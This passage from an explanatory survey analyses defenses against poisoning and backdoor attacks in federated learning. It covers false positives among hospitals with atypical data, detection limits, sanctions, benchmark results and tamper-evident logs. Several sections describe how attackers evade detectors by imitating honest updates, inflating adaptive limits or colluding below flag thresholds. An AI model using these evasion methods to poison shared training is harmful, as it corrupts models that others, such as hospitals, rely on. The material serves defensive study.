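Repeating the test seems an obvious way to reduce false positives. It is easiest to follow in terms of odds. Before any test, the odds that a given participant is malicious are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An attacker is 19 times as likely to be flagged as an honest participant (95 percent against 5 percent), so each flag multiplies the odds by 19:

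| Flags in a row | Odds of malice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| 1 | 19 to 49 | 28% |
| 2 | 361 to 49 | 88% |
| 3 | 6,859 to 49 | 99.3% |

Waiting for several flags before expelling a participant works only if the flags are independent, so that a false flag in one round doesn't make another more likely in the next. If the detector wrongly flags an honest participant in 5 percent of rounds, that participant has only an 8 percent chance of avoiding every flag over 50 independent rounds (0.95⁵⁰). A consortium that expelled members at the first flag would lose about 905 of its 980 honest members. But the chance that an honest participant collects ten or more flags is under 0.02 percent, while an attacker whom the detector catches 95 percent of the time would have ten after about 11 rounds. Expelling members at ten flags would therefore remove nearly all the attackers and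 probably no honest members.

A children's hospital breaks the assumption that flags in different rounds are independent. Its patients caused the first flag, and it will have the same patients in the next round. *SpectralKrum* (2025) gives the similar example of a hospital whose scans reflect the population of its region. If the detector flags a hospital in every round because of its patients, the second flag adds no evidence to the first, since an attacker would also have been flagged again.

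The average false-positive rate doesn't show this problem. In all three cases below, the detector flags an average of 49 honest participants per round, or 5 percent of all honest participants.

| Who receives the false flags | Honest participants with at least one flag after 50 rounds | Honest participants with ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with equal probability | 905 | 0.2 on average |
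| 49 participants with unusual data, in every round | 49 | 49 |
| 98 participants 41% of the time, the other 882 1% of the time | 446 | 98 |

In the second case, the rule of ten flags expels 49 honest participants along with the 20 attackers, so only 29 percent of those expelled are attackers. Fifty rounds of evidence are little better than one here. The third case is worse, because the rule expels 98 honest participants, whereas a single round would have flagged 49.

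Waiting for repeated evidence also gives attackers time. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) presents FedMAST, a defense with one test that can't flag a participant before its fifth appearance. The experiments select 10 of 100 participants each round, so a fifth appearance takes about 50 rounds on average. An attacker can sometimes replace the whole model in a single round, so an operator who waits to judge a participant must still handle each suspicious update as it arrives.

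### How far any detector can go

Better scores reduce both errors, but only up to a point. Suppose a detector flags every update that falls in some set A. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that an honest update falls in A, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the probability that a malicious one falls outside:

FPR + FNR = P_honest(A) + 1 − P_malicious(A)

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. P_malicious(A) can't exceed P_honest(A) by more than TV, whichever set the operator picks, so

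FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − TV

Pichler and colleagues use the equivalent bound for a detector that must decide whether a training set contains a backdoor. A detector reaches the bound if it knows the clean and backdoored distributions exactly. No operator has that knowledge, and the paper proves that even knowing the clean distribution exactly isn't enough. If the data can take infinitely many values, then for every detector without information about the attack, there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than a random guess.

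The example detector, with a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 5 percent each, is possible only if TV is at least 0.9. If attackers imitate honest updates well enough to reduce TV to 0.3, the two error rates add up to at least 70 percent. An operator who flags no more than 5 percent of honest participants will then miss at least 65 percent of attackers.

Observing more rounds makes poisoning easier to detect, but only slowly if the attacker keeps the distance small in each round. Over T independent rounds, the distance between the two sequences of updates is at most T times the distance in one round. If an attacker keeps the distance to 0.01 per round, the false positive and false negative rates still add up to at least 50 percent after 50 rounds.

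The bound applies separately to each kind of honest participant. Suppose the 20 attackers copy the 49 honest participants with unusual data so well that their updates have the same distribution, and the other 931 honest participants never send anything similar. The TV between the attackers and the honest participants as a whole is then 0.95, and a detector that flags all 69 would have a false-positive rate of only 5 percent and no false negatives. But the TV between the attackers and the 49 is 0, so any detector that catches 95 percent of the attackers must also flag 95 percent of the 49. An auditor should therefore ask for false-positive rates by type of hospital.

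### Matching the sanction to the evidence

An operator doesn't have to choose between full acceptance and expulsion. It can reduce a participant's weight. It can also quarantine the participant, which here means that the server stores its updates without using them and keeps sending it the shared model while the operator investigates. The cost rule gives a different answer for each response, because a wrongful expulsion costs much more than a wrongful cut in weight. With invented costs, the choice could look like this:

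| Response | Cost if the participant is honest | Cost if it is malicious | Cheapest when the probability of malice is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep at full weight | 0 | 100 | below 3% |
| Reduce the weight | 2 | 30 | 3% to 24% |
| Quarantine | 10 | 5 | 24% to 95% |
| Expel | 100 | 0 | above 95% |

Each boundary comes from the same formula, applied to the difference between two neighboring responses. Compared with a reduced weight, quarantine does 8 more in harm to an honest participant and prevents 25 more in harm from a malicious one, so the boundary is 8 / (8 + 25), or 24 percent. If the flags were independent, the odds calculated above would justify quarantine after one flag and expulsion only after three.

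Reducing a participant's weight suits weak evidence. Abacha and colleagues give trusted participants a weight of 1.0 and those cleared by a second test a weight of 0.7. For those still under suspicion, the server replaces the most suspicious layers with the same layers from a similar trusted participant and gives the result a weight of 0.3. Bhaskar and colleagues used only temporary weight reductions and reached 84 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 41 percent for plain averaging.

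An attacker can make up for a lower weight by sending a larger number, so the server must also limit the size of updates. A lower weight can also nearly exclude an honest hospital without anyone noticing. If only the eight honest hospitals take part and the one that sent 3.0 has a weight of 0.3, the weighted average is 1.08. That is much closer to the 1.0 the server would get without this hospital than to the 1.25 at full weight. The hospital has lost two thirds of its influence, possibly in every round.

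FedSurrogate replaces part of a flagged hospital's contribution with another hospital's parameters, so the log has to name the donor as well. The published description contradicts itself about the second test. It associates high scores with honest participants but says that suspects with low scores are readmitted. Anyone explaining to a hospital why it had not been cleared would therefore have to rely on the code.

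Quarantine keeps a suspected hospital's updates out of the model before anyone has determined whether the hospital is an attacker. The main harm to an honest hospital is delay. Once the operator clears the hospital, the server can't simply add the stored updates, because the hospital computed them from older versions of the shared model. The consortium should therefore set a deadline for the investigation, or quarantine may last until training ends.

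An appeal can supply the different kind of evidence that expulsion needs. Suppose a reviewer examines the 68 flagged participants from the base-rate example, clears 90 percent of the honest ones, and mistakenly clears 10 percent of the guilty. About 5 honest and 17 guilty participants remain, so the guilty share rises from 28 to 78 percent. The reviewer has to examine only 68 cases instead of 1,000. An appeal can help even when 50 more rounds of detection would not, because the reviewer can check the ages of a hospital's patients, which are not available to any detector. With the invented costs, though, 78 percent still isn't enough for expulsion.

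All this assumes that participants return. If a phone takes part only once, the operator can do little more than accept, shrink or drop its one update.

### The same errors inside a robust rule

A robust rule doesn't flag anyone as an attacker, but most such rules require the operator to estimate the number of attackers in advance. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, examine what happens when this estimate, f̂, differs from the true number, f. Underestimating f resembles a false negative, and overestimating it resembles a false positive.

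The trimmed mean, which drops the f̂ highest and f̂ lowest values, shows both. The honest average of the hospitals' numbers is 1.25 in every column:

| Assumed attackers | Two attackers send 9 | Two attackers send 1,000 | The eight honest hospitals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | 201.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.28 | 126.15 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

If the operator assumes one attacker and there are two, one malicious value survives the trimming, and the attackers can move the result as far as they like. Chen and colleagues prove that training can diverge when the operator assumes too few attackers, even on well-behaved problems.

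An assumption that is too high never causes that kind of failure, but it has a price. Chen and colleagues prove that the robustness coefficient κ, which limits the squared error relative to the spread among honest updates, can't be smaller than

f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

For 20 participants with two attackers, this gives:

| Assumed attackers | Smallest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.385 |
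| 8 | 0.8 |

The reason is the same ambiguity that limits every robust rule. Suppose 15 of 20 hospitals send 1.0 and five send 3.0. A rule that must withstand five attackers has to return 1.0, because the five that sent 3.0 might all be malicious. If those five are honest, and the only attackers are two of the hospitals that sent 1.0, the honest average is 1.56. The rule's squared error is 0.31, which is 0.385 times the honest spread of 0.80, as the formula predicts. The five honest hospitals have no influence on the result because the operator prepared for five attackers when there were only two.

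Robust aggregation rules can introduce error even when nobody attacks. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that a rule's worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of attackers it can tolerate. For the trimmed mean, the coefficient of this error is f̂ / (n − f̂), where n is the number of participants and f̂ is the assumed number of attackers. With 20 participants, it is 0.11 for two assumed attackers and 0.67 for eight. The median doesn't require the operator to choose f̂, but its coefficient is 0.82, so an operator who uses it to avoid guessing f̂ always accepts the worst-case error that comes with nearly the maximum protection. The plain average has no error when there are no attackers.

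Chen and colleagues also measured both mistakes on CIFAR-10, with 16 participants and the trimmed mean. The attackers sent random noise. Accuracy was as follows, where 10 percent is what random guessing would achieve:

| Assumed attackers | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
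| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Missing one of four attackers lowered performance by 43 to 50 points. Preparing for three more attackers than were present lowered it by 2 points when participants had similar data and by 11 when their data were very different.

An operator can use the cost rule to choose between no protection and protection against four attackers, measuring losses in points of accuracy. With similar data, needless protection loses 2.3 points and missing protection loses 65.8, so protection is worthwhile if the probability of an attack exceeds 3.4 percent. With very different data, the losses are 17.1 and 44.6 points, and the probability has to exceed 28 percent. An operator who expects to notice a collapse to 10 percent accuracy and restart from a saved model could accept an even higher probability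 of attack before adding protection, though this wouldn't work for a backdoor.

### Who pays for false positives

In both approaches, honest participants with atypical data are the most likely to be harmed. In *RAB²-DEF*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera (2024) measured this for a detector by counting how often two defenses discarded participants with skewed data, whom they call "poor clients".

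The older defense, DDaBA, ranks participants by how accurate their models are on test images held by the server. A hospital that has seen few of the conditions in the test set will rank low, just like a poisoner. RAB²-DEF instead compares maps of the pixels that influenced each participant's model, much as *SHERPA* does, and discards participants whose maps differ too much from the others'. An atypical participant's model may be less accurate but still rely on the right part of the image. In the published examples, the attackers' maps highlight scattered pixels.

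The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| | DDaBA | RAB²-DEF |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical participants discarded per round, label flipping | 1.03 | 0.15 |
| Attackers discarded per round, label flipping | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Atypical participants discarded per round, backdoor | 1.72 | 0.31 |
| Attackers discarded per round, backdoor | 3.39 | 4.18 |

RAB²-DEF produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives against the backdoor, which changing the threshold on the old score could not have achieved. But on handwritten digits, it discarded an average of 4.43 label-flipping attackers per round, fewer than DDaBA's 4.92. It will also flag some honest participants by chance. Its limit is about three times the average score, and 4.8 percent of honest participants will exceed it if the scores follow the exponential distribution that the paper assumes.

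Excluded participants ended up with less accurate models. In the backdoor test on CIFAR-10, atypical participants had an average accuracy of 70 percent under DDaBA and 85 percent under RAB²-DEF. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues assumed that a discarded participant has to use the model it trained alone, while the others receive the shared one. But DDaBA seldom discarded anyone in some of the tests, which is hard to reconcile with such a large gap. The figures therefore probably describe the loss of accuracy for excluded participants better than the average loss for all atypical ones.

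An easy way for an operator to reduce harm is to ignore a hospital's update but still give the hospital the shared model. The hospital would then lose its influence on the model but still benefit from the other hospitals' data. This may help less than it appears to, since a model trained without data from children could still perform badly on the hospital's own patients.

Evidence from real institutions is scarce. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning and found that fewer than 10 percent tested their methods on data from the field they were meant for. Taik and colleagues also criticize schemes that reward participants according to their measured contribution, because they can penalize a bank for serving a minority population whose data differ from the majority's.

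A consortium can gather some of the missing evidence itself. Before training starts, each hospital could run several trial rounds on records that an independent party has checked, using software that the same party controls. Every flag in those rounds would be a false positive. The operator could use the results to set its limits, and a hospital that the detector flagged in every trial round would have strong evidence for a later appeal.

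## How the two approaches perform against the same attacks

Researchers who propose a defense usually choose their own attacks to test it, so their results are hard to compare. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues present FLPoison, a benchmark that runs the same attacks against every defense. It combines 15 attacks, 17 defenses, two image collections, two training algorithms and two levels of heterogeneity, for a total of 2,040 settings.

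The image collections were CIFAR-10 and MNIST, whose handwritten digits are much easier to classify. Participants send an update after a single training step under the first algorithm, FedSGD, and train for longer before sending one under the second, FedOpt.

### Different defenses win against different attacks

The figures in the table below are percentages, averaged over both algorithms and both levels of heterogeneity. Accuracy is measured under eight model-poisoning attacks, most of which are meant to make the model worse overall. Attack success is measured under seven data-poisoning attacks, mostly backdoors, and is the share of targeted test images that the model got wrong in the way the attacker wanted.

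| Defense | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| FLTrust (detector) | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| DnC (detector) | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLAME (both approaches) | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| Median (tolerance) | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Krum (tolerance) | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
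| Multi-Krum (tolerance) | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Average of six detectors | 76.7 | 63.2 | 38.6 | 31.9 |
| Average of ten tolerance-based rules | 61.5 | 60.5 | 57.0 | 43.8 |

The detectors are more accurate than the tolerance-based rules by 15 points on MNIST but by less than 3 on CIFAR-10, where one detector, FoolsGold, failed to run and another, DeepSight, ran only in some settings. Much of the lead comes from FLTrust, which scores updates against clean data held by the server. In the benchmark, the server's data came from the same distribution as the participants', an advantage a real operator may not have. The other detectors average 61.0 percent on CIFAR-10, about the same as the tolerance-based rules.

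The grouping is also debatable. DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and drops those furthest along it. But like Multi-Krum, it drops a preset number of updates, so it excludes honest updates even when nobody attacks.

For backdoors, whether a defense discards whole updates seems to matter more than whether it counts as a detector. On CIFAR-10, Krum and Multi-Krum held attack success to about 9 percent, while the median, which works on each parameter separately, did little better than plain averaging. Against model poisoning on MNIST, the median did better than Krum, which did worse than no defense. One of the attacks is designed to make Krum select a poisoned update. If it succeeds, the result contains no honest updates to dilute the damage.

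FLAME is among the top five defenses in every column but first in none. It depends on attackers being well in the minority. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of attackers on MNIST from 10 to 48 percent, accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 20 percent with FLAME and 35 percent with Krum, but only about 1 percent with FLTrust and DnC.

The defenses also differ in computing time, and an auditor who repeats the server's calculation has to spend that time again. Rules based on robust statistics, such as the median and Krum, took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. DnC took 735 times as long and FoolsGold 1,634 times.

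### How much accuracy heterogeneity costs

These are the MNIST results under model poisoning again, separated by how similar the participants' data were:

| Defense | Similar data | Different data | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 94% | 90% | 5 |
| DnC | 96% | 70% | 26 |
| FLAME | 90% | 63% | 27 |
| Median | 89% | 56% | 33 |
| Krum | 71% | 46% | 26 |
| Plain average | 73% | 52% | 21 |

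The median is almost as good as FLAME when participants have similar data, but only 4 points better than no defense when their data differ. Several of the attacks keep a poisoned update as close to the honest updates as those are to each other, so they can do more harm when the honest updates vary more.

But the loss depends heavily on the training algorithm. On CIFAR-10 with FedOpt, the median fell only from 71.7 to 71.0 percent and Multi-Krum from 73.6 to 71.5. With FedSGD, the median lost 10 points and Multi-Krum 21. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer local training evens out small deviations and makes large ones stand out. A consortium of very different hospitals could therefore gain as much by changing how its members train as by changing its defense.

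### Filter first, then tolerate the rest

Some designs use a detector to remove the obvious poisoners and a tolerance-based method to limit the harm from those it misses. *FLAME* (2021) describes three stages:

1. **Filter.** The server compares the directions of all updates and looks for one cluster that contains more than half of them. It excludes everything outside that cluster. This removes poisoned updates that point in an unusual direction.
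2. **Clip.** It shortens every remaining update that is longer than the median length. This limits attackers who point in an ordinary direction but send a very large update.
3. **Add noise.** It adds random numbers to the combined model, in proportion to the median length. This is meant to erase backdoors too subtle for the other two stages.

All ten hospitals in the running example sent positive numbers, so their updates all have the same direction and the filter would keep all ten. The median length is 1.05, so clipping would shorten 1.1, 1.3, 3.0 and both 9s to 1.05. The average before noise would be 0.985, compared with an honest average of 1.25. Clipping at the median shortens many honest updates in every round, so a shortened update is no reason to suspect its sender.

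The filter and the clipping reduce the amount of noise needed. In a test on network traffic with 40 attackers among 100 participants, noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at a level that cut accuracy to 54.2 percent. After filtering, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy was 80.5 percent. With clipping as well, accuracy was 100 percent. The mathematical argument for the noise covers only linear models, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental. In *FLAME*'s tests, backdoors succeeded at most 4 percent of the time. The averages of about 18 and 22 percent in FLPoison cover a different mix of attacks, but they suggest that an operator shouldn't count on a rate as low as 4 percent.

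*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) combines a different filter with a different robust rule. The server replaces each parameter value with one of 45 symbols, each standing for a range of values, which makes some small differences between participants easier to detect. It then groups similar participants. If it finds more than one group, it splits the participants into two and excludes the smaller part. The robust rule then picks, for each parameter, the value around which the remaining participants' values are most concentrated. For the ten hospitals, that would be close to 1.0.

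### Good accuracy can hide wrongful exclusions

FLPoison measures accuracy and attack success, but not how many honest participants each defense excludes. The experiments with FLAegis show how much this can leave out. They involved 50 participants with handwritten characters from a collection that is naturally heterogeneous:

| Situation | Participants classified correctly | Accuracy with both stages | Accuracy with the filter and a plain average |
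|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 79% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| 10% attackers who stay close to honest updates | 73% | 83.3% | 80.9% |
| 40% attackers who copy an honest participant | 82% | 81.5% | 59.2% |
| 40% attackers who flip labels | 100% | 83.9% | 84.9% |

When nobody attacks, every classification error is a false positive, so the filter excluded about ten of the 50 honest participants. Model accuracy was still within about a percentage point of the 84.5 percent that plain averaging reached without attackers, so an operator watching only accuracy would have no reason to suspect a problem.

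The filter worked perfectly against label flipping, probably because clear attackers form their own group. When there are no clear attackers, any split has to separate honest participants from one another. *FLAME* criticizes earlier detectors for this weakness, but its own filter also excluded about 32 percent of honest participants when Abacha and colleagues tested it.

When the filter failed against attackers who copied an honest participant, the second stage raised the model's accuracy from 59.2 to 81.5 percent. But it can't correct the filter's list of excluded participants. In the second row of the table, the filter misclassified about 14 participants. There were only five attackers, so at least nine of the 45 honest participants must have been wrongly excluded.

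The recent paper *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* also examines errors about individual participants, comparing its detector, SafeFL, with seven other detectors and three robust rules under eleven attacks. SafeFL's server generates artificial test data from the shared models of early rounds and measures how badly each participant's model fits that data. One version accepts only participants whose loss is below the median, so it flags about half of them in every round. With two attackers among ten hospitals, at least three of the five flagged hospitals would be honest. The other version groups participants by loss, so the number of exclusions isn't fixed in advance.

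*FL-CLEANER* (2025) reports that its defense blocks untargeted attacks on heterogeneous data with almost no false positives, but only reduces the effects of backdoors. The FLPoison benchmark didn't include this defense, so its results can't confirm or contradict either claim.

### A different rule in every round

The server in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) switches among defenses. In each round, it applies several, including the median, Krum and DnC, to the same updates, tests the resulting models on a small validation set, and keeps the best one.

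The choice of test cases can determine how much influence an unusual hospital has, as the choice of root dataset can in FLTrust, although here the server never scores the hospital itself.

In experiments with 30 participants, no single defense was best against every attack. Each fixed rule collapsed under at least one attack, while switching between defenses avoided these collapses and had the best average accuracy. A validation set of 100 examples was usually enough, and 1,000 improved the results only slightly. With just ten examples, switching sometimes did worse than picking a defense at random.

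### Attackers who know the defense

An attacker who knows how a defense works can design updates to get around it. *FLAME* tests this with 80 attackers among 200 participants. The attackers varied how strongly they poisoned their data, so that no clear gap separated their updates from the honest ones. The backdoor worked every time when the filter was used alone, but never when all three stages were used. With all three, the model also classified all ordinary inputs correctly.

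The published rates imply that the server excluded about 82 honest participants, or two thirds of them, but only about five of the 80 attackers. Clipping and noise made the other 75 attackers' contributions harmless, so an operator can't use the quality of the final model as evidence that the exclusions were right. If the operator had expelled everyone the filter flagged, attackers would have been a large majority of the remaining participants.

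Yue and colleagues also attacked their own defense. Their attacker looks for a model that performs poorly but is close to the one the server expects, then steers training toward it. When 30 percent of participants were attackers, this lowered accuracy by about 8 to 10 percent more than other attacks did. They conclude that existing defenses should not be regarded as secure.

Attackers can also exploit limits that adjust to the updates. Raynal and Troncoso (2025), in *On the Conflict Between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, examined a rule whose limit grows when participants disagree. Attackers who increased the disagreement nearly tripled the limit, which let them move the model about three times as fast. An auditor could check every comparison with that limit and find no mistake, because the attackers had influenced the limit.

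### What the log of a combined defense must separate

A combined defense can treat a hospital in several ways in the same round, so one entry reading "accepted" or "rejected" isn't enough. The log should record each stage separately:

| Stage | Entry for one hospital | What an auditor needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Inside or outside the main group | All updates and the grouping settings |
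| Clipping | Length before and after | The lengths of all updates, including excluded ones |
| Noise | None, since it affects the whole model | The amount of noise and the random seed |
| Choice among rules | Its treatment under the chosen rule | The validation set and every candidate's score |

In FLAME, the server clips accepted updates using the median length of all updates, including those the filter rejected. If the operator deletes the rejected updates to save space or protect privacy, nobody can later verify how the server clipped the accepted ones.

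FLAME also keeps no memory between rounds. This helps when participants come and go, but the operator has to track repeated exclusions of the same hospital because FLAME does not detect them.

In the design by Yue and colleagues, a count of exclusions is, on its own, weak evidence about a hospital's conduct. Krum might exclude a hospital in round 12, and the median might use some of its values in round 13, even if the hospital sent the same update both times. The server would change the rule because of a validation score for the whole model, which doesn't measure the hospital's conduct.

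While an operator still has the updates, it can test whether excluding a hospital made a difference by running the later stages with and without that hospital and comparing the two models on agreed test cases. If the models perform equally well, the exclusion did little for that round's model, and the operator has a weak case for a harsher sanction.

### Does protection against poisoning prevent learning?

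Raynal and Troncoso argue that better engineering can't remove these problems, because robustness conflicts with the reason for training together. A hospital trains with others to learn what it can't learn from its own data, so it must accept updates that differ from what it already knows. A malicious update may differ in the same way.

They divide defenses into two kinds. The first measures how far an update is from some reference, as Multi-Krum and centered clipping do. A limit loose enough to accept the unusual hospital's 3.0 also accepts an attacker's 3.0, while a tighter one keeps the server from learning about that hospital's patients. Malicious changes within the limit can also add up over many rounds. According to their theorem, a server with enough information to set the reference and the limit so that only good updates passed could already train a good model alone.

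The second kind of defense tests the model on data that the defender holds. Researchers argue that the better a defender can learn on its own, the better it can judge updates. In one experiment, a participant with a random 10 percent of the MNIST training data accepted between 31 and 37 percent of the harmful updates it received, even though nobody was attacking. As its data improved, it judged updates more accurately but had less to gain from the other participants.

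They also tested three distance-based defenses on MNIST. Two of the 20 participants were attackers, who canceled out the honest updates and pushed the model toward a useless one. The model learned nothing when the participants' data differed, and when the data were similar, it learned but the attackers kept gaining influence. In a separate test, a tight limit stopped both the attack and the learning, while a loose one sped up both.

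In their medical example, ten participants, two of them malicious, trained a model to predict diabetes. Its error rate was 32 percent, the same as the best result in the study they were reproducing, but it had learned to answer "no diabetes" for every patient. An auditor who checked only the overall error rate would have missed this. Since the original study did no better on that measure, it's unclear how good the model would have been without the attack.

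The published abstract concludes that these defenses are unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as health care, but the proofs do not support a conclusion that strong.

First, the theorem about distances rules out a perfect separation of good and bad updates. A hospital may still be better off with an imperfect defense than on its own. The result by Yin and colleagues for participants with similar data gives a sense of scale. A hospital training alone on N examples has an error of the order of 1/√N. If ten hospitals use a trimmed mean and a fifth of them are malicious, the error is of the order of

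0.2 / √N + 1 / √(10N) ≈ 0.52 / √N

Ignoring constant factors, which could change the comparison, the honest hospitals roughly halve their error by learning together, although the attackers still pose a risk. This calculation doesn't apply when hospitals have very different patients, and the objection to learning together is then much stronger.

Second, judging a model usually takes less data than training one. With 500 test scans, a hospital can measure the accuracy of a model that is right 90 percent of the time to within about 3 percentage points, but it could hardly train a good model on so few. The proof for distance-based defenses shows that a perfect judge of updates could train a model by searching through possible updates until it found good ones. Raynal and Troncoso acknowledge that this search is inefficient, and it would be impractical for a model with millions of parameters. But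 the hospital can't use the 500 scans to judge a model on kinds of patients missing from them, which are the patients it most needs to learn about from others.

Third, the attackers in their experiments are unusually well informed. The attack works best if they see everyone else's updates before sending their own, although they can use estimates from earlier rounds instead. A server that accepts only encrypted updates until the deadline would make the attack harder but not impossible.

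Raynal and Troncoso did not analyze defenses that combine distances with tests of behavior, but they expect such defenses to face the same conflict. FLAME's results under adaptive attack only partly fit that expectation. Its filter could not identify the attackers, but the model still learned its task and the backdoor failed. The argument is therefore more convincing as a reason to doubt that defenses can identify attackers than as a reason to give up on tolerating them. It also applies only to defenders who have just the updates and their own data. A consortium of hospitals can demand more, such as evidence of how a member produced its update.

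## Proving that participants and server followed the procedure

A consortium can learn from a score of 1.95 that an update is unusual, but not whether the hospital that sent it broke a rule. To determine that, it needs rules for how everyone must behave and records that others can use to check whether they did.

Suppose the ten hospitals' server has promised to take the median. It signs a list of the ten numbers it received, then signs a combined update of 2.8. The median of those numbers is 1.05, so anyone with both signed statements can prove that the server didn't follow its procedure. Unlike a detector's flag, which is weak evidence when poisoners are rare, this proof is equally strong however rarely servers cheat. It doesn't show intent, since a software fault could also have produced the 2.8.

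### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

In *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (2006), Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel argued that many computer networks should detect faulty machines instead of hiding the effects of their faults. Hiding the effects of up to f faulty machines requires at least 3f + 1 machines, while detecting the faults requires only f + 1. For two faulty machines, that means a network of seven machines rather than three. But detection comes after the fault, which is too late if someone has deleted every copy of a document. Model poisoning is easier to reverse, as long as the operator can restore a saved copy before any doctor uses the poisoned model.

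Their system, described by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, works as follows:

1. Every machine logs each message it sends or receives. Each entry gets a fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so a change to an old entry alters every fingerprint after it.
2. Every message carries the sender's latest fingerprint, signed. The recipient answers with its own. Each side has now committed itself to everything in its log so far.
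3. Other machines, called witnesses, collect the signed fingerprints and check that they all fit into one log.
4. The witnesses replay the log. They feed the recorded inputs to a reference copy of the software and compare its outputs with the recorded ones.
5. A machine that doesn't answer a request is "suspected" until it does. A machine is "exposed" once a witness holds signed evidence that contradicts correct behavior.

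Step 3 would catch a server that sends different versions of the shared model to different hospitals. The server would have to keep a separate log for each version, and the logs' signed fingerprints would not fit into a single chain. The signatures also settle disputes. If the server claims a hospital sent 9 and the hospital says it sent 0.9, the server has to produce a 9 signed by the hospital.

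Haeberlen and colleagues guarantee that no correct machine ever exposes another correct machine. A coalition of attackers can't frame an honest hospital, because the evidence has to include the hospital's own signature on something a correct hospital would never have sent. A children's hospital can't get this guarantee from any statistical detector. The guarantee that faulty machines will be caught is weaker. If a fault affects a correct machine, the witnesses eventually expose or permanently suspect the culprit or an accomplice, provided that at least one of the culprit's witnesses is honest. Innocent machines are protected even without an honest witness.

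The strictest version suits a small group of hospitals better than a large number of phones, because the number of messages grows with the square of the number of machines. It becomes impractical beyond a few hundred machines. If the operator accepts a small chance of missing a fault, the growth is only logarithmic. *The Fault Detection Problem* later found that the minimum number of extra messages grows in proportion to the number of machines, unless all the machines have to agree about one that failed to send a message.

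### Training correctly on poisoned data

The replay method of Haeberlen and colleagues checks that outputs follow from inputs, but it can't check the inputs. They give the example of a weather station, which can report a light breeze as a heavy gale without breaking any of its network's rules.

Replaying a participant's training does not detect data poisoning if the participant ran the official program on the poisoned data. A hospital that relabels its tumor scans "healthy" and then runs the official program will pass every replay, as will a hospital whose records an outsider has corrupted.

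A consortium can narrow the gap by adding rules. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a shared storage system in which users declare how much space they will contribute. If users may declare zero, nobody can expose a freeloader, but a required minimum makes freeloading a provable violation. A consortium could similarly require each hospital to publish a fingerprint of its dataset before the first round. Changing the labels in round 400 would then break a rule, although changing them before publishing the fingerprint would not.

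Replaying a hospital's training is also harder than replaying a server's median. The inspector needs all the inputs, including patient records, and so would probably have to work inside the hospital. The program must also give the same output every time. Training draws examples at random, so the hospital has to log the random seed. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the last digits. The consortium would have to require slower settings that avoid this, or tolerate small differences and accept that an attacker could hide tampering within them.

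An inspector can catch persistent cheating without replaying every round. If a hospital invents its update in a tenth of all rounds, replaying 22 rounds chosen at random catches it with a probability of about 90 percent (1 − 0.9²²). If it invents only one update in 1,000 rounds, the same 22 replays have a 2.2 percent chance of finding it. One invented update can be enough to replace the whole model, so the server still needs a defense against a single large attack. Spot checks also push a dishonest hospital from inventing updates toward poisoning its data, which was the less harmful attack in the comparison by Boudou and colleagues.

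### Giving several workers the same batch

A company that trains on its own data but rents the computers can check the work more directly by giving several machines the same batch of examples. Machines that follow the same program return the same update, so if the updates differ, at least one machine departed from the program.

The number of copies determines what the company learns. Let q be the largest number of malicious machines it expects. With q + 1 copies, at least one answer is honest and will contradict any false answer, so the company can detect that something is wrong but can't tell which answer is correct. With 2q + 1 copies, the honest answers form a majority. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, note that no scheme can guarantee exact recovery with fewer. If q is 2, all the work must be done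 five times.

Their own scheme saves work by overlapping the assignments. In one example, a batch is split among seven machines in 35 portions, and each portion goes to a different group of three machines. Any two machines share five portions. If at most two machines are malicious, an honest machine can disagree with at most two others, so the company can safely flag any machine that disagrees with three or more.

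Two cooperating attackers can stay below that limit. For example, machines 1 and 2 can give the same false answer on just two portions, the one they share with machine 3 and the one they share with machine 4. Each attacker then disagrees with only two machines, so neither is flagged, but together they outvote the honest machine both times and spoil two of the 35 portions. The rule never flags an honest machine, but it lets careful attackers do a little damage.

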